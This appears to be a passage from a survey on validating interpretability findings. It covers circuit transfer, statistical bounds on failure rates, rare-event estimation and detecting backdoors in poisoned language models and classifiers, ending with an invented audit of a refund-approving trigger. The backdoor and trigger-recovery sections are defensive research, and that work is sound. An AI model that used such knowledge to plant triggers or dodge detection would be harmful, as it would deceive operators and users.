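*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a similar test. Researchers found a circuit using purpose-built questions, then removed it while models answered questions from three existing datasets, including Natural Questions and HotPotQA. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed random connections. The circuit evidently matters for those questions, but other components may be just as necessary.

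*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one attention head in GPT-2 small, known as 10.7, and measured how much of the head's effect on natural text the paper's explanation covers. Earlier studies on narrow sets of prompts had found that this head lowers the score of the correct answer, such as "Mary" in the indirect-object task.

On natural text, this behaviour is useful. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*. The head looked harmful in the narrow tasks because their prompts made the copied word the right answer.

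Part of the evidence is a calculation from the weights alone. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, it predicts that when the head attends to a token, that token will be among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. This was nearly as common on real text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, where it happened in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

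To measure how complete the explanation is, they restricted the head to copy suppression and compared the damage with that from removing its direct effect on the output altogether:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. For example, if removing the head's effect gives a divergence of 0.10 and restricting the head gives 0.023, the explanation covers 77% of the effect. The measured share was 76.9% on OpenWebText, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head had the largest effect.

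This is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role on real data. The explanation is incomplete, because the restricted head keeps its original attention to the tokens that the model is most likely to repeat. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. The result also covers only one head, and a complete circuit would be harder to verify across a whole corpus.

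### A test on self-sampled text

All these comparisons used human-designed prompts or human-written text. No published study seems to have found circuits on text the network generated and then scored them on a real corpus. Existing tools are sufficient for such an experiment.

A Pythia model would again be a good choice, since its training data, the Pile, is public. The researchers would sample text from the model given only the start token, without excluding unlikely tokens. In both the samples and the Pile, they would look for places where a run of tokens repeats and the model predicts the token that followed it the first time. For the corrupted version, they would replace the second occurrence of the run with tokens of similar frequency.

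Copying mechanisms transferred well in earlier tests but might not here. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, which would fill the samples with copying unlike the copying in the Pile. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which models produced similar-looking repetition through different internal computations.

The researchers would fit at least five circuits to each kind of text, all with the same number of edges, and score each circuit on new examples of both kinds. All scoring would be at edge level, with substitute activations from the same source. They should report high percentiles of the error as well as the average. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 225 test examples per condition, so an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of two percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the standard error would be 0.3 points.

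If circuits from self-sampled text had about the same error on the Pile as circuits from the Pile, the copying mechanism would hold on real data for that model. If they had higher error, the researchers could repeat the test on examples matched for token frequency, the distance between the two runs and the model's confidence. Matching would help identify the cause, but an analyst without real data couldn't do it, so the unmatched result is the one that matters in practice.

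The two-cue networks could serve as a control. A circuit fitted only to prompts with the copying cue should fail on prompts with the other cue. If it didn't, the test would be too weak to detect a missing mechanism.

This experiment would take a modest amount of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of GPU time for their 75 circuits, including choosing the thresholds, and this experiment needs only ten circuits per model. A second task would be worth the extra time, because good transfer on copying is weak evidence of good transfer on tasks such as tracking which object is in which box.

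## Checks to run when little or no real data is available

A transfer test needs real data, but other checks are possible with little or none. What an analyst has determines which checks to run and how strong a claim they can support:

| What the analyst has | What to do | Strongest claim if the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred real inputs that show the behaviour | Score the mechanism on each input | It fails on at most a stated share of such inputs |
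| Public text or images | Score the mechanism on two unlike collections | It holds on those two collections |
| No suitable inputs, but a similar model with public training data | Rehearse the whole method on that model | Findings of this kind held there at a stated rate |
| Only the network | Run the method on copies with planted mechanisms | The method finds mechanisms like the planted ones at a stated rate |

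### A few hundred real inputs

With real inputs, the analyst should test the mechanism directly, after deciding what counts as a failure. For a circuit, that might be any input where its answer differs from the whole model's. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent inputs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

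With no failures in 300 inputs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of inputs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the analyst can calculate the bound exactly, which gives 26% for ten inputs. One failure in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

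Only inputs that show the behaviour count towards the number of tests, $n$. For a unit that responds to one photograph in a hundred, 300 random photographs give only about three tests. If all three succeed, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

The inputs also have to be independent. Suppose 300 messages come from 30 conversations, and the messages in each conversation all pass or all fail. The analyst then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

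Whether a test finds zero failures also depends on how well it detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a report that none occurred. A test that compares only the most likely next token, for instance, can miss large changes in the other probabilities.

### Failures that happen once in a million inputs

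A few hundred inputs are too few to test for a mechanism that is active on one input in a million. The chance that 300 random inputs include even one such case is about 0.03%. An analyst who finds no case has barely any evidence that the mechanism is absent, because that result is 99.97% likely even if the mechanism exists. A 95% chance of seeing the mechanism at least once would take about 3 million inputs. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the mechanism would be active about once a day.

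Backdoors are harder still, because the trigger may not appear at all until an attack.

Some methods estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them to occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token, using tokens for which that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against more than 4 billion random samples.

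Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common than it is under the original distribution $p$, then multiplies each result by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the difference. Suppose a model fails only when a message contains a word found in one message in a million. If half the sampled messages contain the word, each failure counts as $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. With 500 failures in 1,000 samples, the estimated failure rate is $500 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, or one in a million.

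It is hard to know which inputs to make more common. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose them, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens such searches often find no example and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method works with activations instead of text and splits the rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a probability of one in a million, for example, might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. This avoids many of the zeros, but the method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and these may not match the activations that real inputs produce.

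Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they built their own test distributions. An analyst without real data doesn't know that probability, so the estimate would apply only to a distribution the analyst made up.

### Public text or images

Public data can stand in for the missing data, but the analyst should repeat the analysis on a second dataset to see how much the result depends on which dataset is used.

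The label a unit gets can depend heavily on the dataset used to label it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene-classification network by the objects that excite them, once with each of two public sets of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The two sets gave very different labels for 60 of the units. One unit appeared to detect pool tables on ADE20k and horses on Pascal.

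Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each image set, ADE20k and Pascal, to find directions in the network's activations for 32 concepts. The two directions for a concept usually both detected it well, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1. The researchers suspect this is because the two sets differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using images similar to the network's training data.

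As in a transfer test, the disagreement needs a baseline. The analyst can get one by comparing the results from two halves of the same collection.

Agreement is more informative when the collections differ. Two web collections may both lack the harmful requests that a refusal mechanism responds to, so a web collection and a set of chat transcripts would make a better pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually identify which of their four collections a sentence came from using BERT's activations. An analyst with some real inputs could use such a classifier to choose a stand-in. A collection that the classifier can barely distinguish from the real inputs is probably a better choice than one it can easily tell apart from them.

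### Rehearsing on a model with public training data

An analyst with no suitable data can first try the method on a similar model whose training data is public. The analyst runs the whole analysis without looking at that data, then uses the data to check the findings.

Suppose an analyst finds 40 circuits on text sampled from Pythia 1.4B, and 34 of them hold on the Pile. The failure rate is 15%, with a 95% upper bound of about 27%. Applying this rate to another model requires the strong assumption that the method fails about as often there. In Rai and colleagues' tests, copying circuits transferred far more reliably than indirect-object circuits, so the rehearsal should use the same task as the real analysis. It should also cover models of several sizes, because a rate that changes sharply between two Pythia models is a poor guide to the rate in a much larger one.

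The Gaperon models are useful for practising trigger recovery. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) put 25,600 poisoned texts for each of the two language-switching triggers into the training data, and each model saw every poisoned text once. The triggers then worked on 89.6% to 99.3% of new texts, depending on the model and language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces some of the poisoned texts, including a meeting notice that switches to French partway through a list of organisations.

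Godey and colleagues trained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so there was one poisoned text for every 39 to 78 million tokens. A few hundred passages drawn at random from this data would almost certainly include no poisoned text. The rehearsal works because the analyst can look up the triggers afterwards. The developers also added 130 entries of invented facts, which could be used to check methods that look for stored knowledge.

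Testing a method on Gaperon first can't show how well the method works against an attacker who tries to hide a trigger from it, because Gaperon's developers wanted researchers to study the triggers in their models.

### Planted triggers as an answer key

Casper and colleagues used the 12 backdoors in their image classifier to test nine methods of synthesising features. Four of the triggers were patches, four were natural objects such as forks, and four were styles, such as a jellybean texture applied to the whole image.

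Each method produced ten pictures for each trigger. The researchers showed these to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The percentages of correct answers for some of the methods were:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation of the target class, using wave patterns | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
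| Feature visualisation of the target class, using a small network to draw the image | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Feature visualisation with wave patterns, the standard approach, did no better than guessing. When people saw all the pictures together, they did worse than chance on styles, so the pictures probably misled them.

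Even the best scores come from an easy test, since choosing from eight options is easier than naming a trigger unaided. Casper and colleagues point out that poisoning tends to create strong associations, which may be easier to find than accidental faults.

The first challenge of a follow-up competition, which ended in March 2024, was to beat the score of 49% on the same 12 triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record. It trains an image generator to make patches that produce the target label, while penalising patches that look like the target class.

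The second challenge removed the multiple-choice options. Entrants had to name four secret triggers, all natural objects, in the same classifier. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, lists two entries with four correct answers, two with three and one with one. The target label is in brackets:

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
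|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Naming all four triggers without a list of options is much stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score. The two entries that named all four both compared the suspect classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, measures how sensitive a class is to each concept in a named list, then looks for concepts that the class is more sensitive to in the suspect classifier than in the clean one.

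Some of the mistakes repeat a problem from trigger recovery, where a search rebuilds features of the target class. For example, a barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag. Prototype Generation also found that maximising a class's logit tended to hide triggers behind the class's ordinary features.

An analyst can make a similar answer key by planting mechanisms in copies of the network under study. If the method finds 12 out of 12, its miss rate for mechanisms of that kind could still be as high as 22%. The result also may not hold for other kinds. None of the methods in either study reliably helped people identify the style triggers, though several worked well on natural objects.

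### Evidence from the weights

Khilar's weight analysis is a check that doesn't depend on synthesised inputs, because it never runs the suspect model. It requires the suspect model, its base model and a few clean fine-tunes of the same base.

For each token $k$, the method takes the token's typical input $x(k)$ to a layer, measured on the base model, and calculates how strongly the change in the weights, $\Delta W$, acts on it. It then compares the result with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of the same quantity for clean fine-tunes:

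$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x(k)\rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The full method averages $\sigma$ over several weight matrices in each of the early layers and keeps each token's highest $z$.

Comparing with clean models matters because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. Suppose "the" has $\sigma = 9$, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" has $\sigma = 6$, with a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $z$ is 0.5 for "the" and 8 for "ledger", so "ledger" ranks higher.

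The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens in the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Those backdoors used only six trigger phrases. The miss rate could be as high as 19% if the 14 results are independent, or 39% if only the phrases count as independent. An attacker who prepares for the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

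The method ranks some token first in every model, including clean ones, so the analyst has to check whether the top token's score is higher than the top scores in clean models. An early version gave false alarms on two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

If the top token also appears in a string recovered by search, the two findings support each other, since a string that exploits a weakness in the base model isn't especially likely to contain that token. But the agreement doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

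### A worked case

The auditor in the earlier example finds a string that makes a customer-service model approve any refund. Suppose the model is a fine-tune of a public base model, and the string has seven tokens, including "lantern". The company supplies 300 messages from different customers whose requests its staff refused. The auditor didn't use these messages in the search. The numbers below are invented.

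The model approves none of the 300 requests without the string, 288 with it, and 3 with random strings of the same length. The auditor can say that the string works on real messages. Zero approvals without the string suggests that the model wrongly approves no more than about 1% of similar messages, but doesn't rule out other triggers. If the auditor had no messages from the company and had used ones the model wrote, the claim would cover only those.

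Next, the auditor checks whether ordinary models have the same weakness. In five clean customer-service fine-tunes of the same base, the string gets at most 2% of the requests approved. A fresh search on each model finds no string that works on more than 40% of the requests. This suggests that the suspect model is unusual, but with only five models tested, up to 45% of clean fine-tunes could have a comparable weakness without one appearing in the sample.

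The weights add stronger evidence. "Lantern" ranks first among 50,000 tokens, and its score is well above those of the clean models. A random top token would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being one of the seven in the string.

Finally, the auditor plants a different refund trigger in each of 20 copies of the base model and runs the same search on them. The search finds a working string in 18 copies, but the exact planted phrase in only one. In each of those 18 copies, the auditor then disables the components that the recovered string depends on. The planted trigger stops working in 11 of them.

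The auditor can now report that the model approves refunds it should refuse when a message contains this string, that fine-tuning probably created the behaviour, and that "lantern" is probably part of the trigger. The evidence doesn't establish the exact trigger phrase or whether anyone planted it. Since the repair failed in 7 of the 18 rehearsals, the auditor should advise the company to replace the model instead of blocking the string or removing the components it uses.
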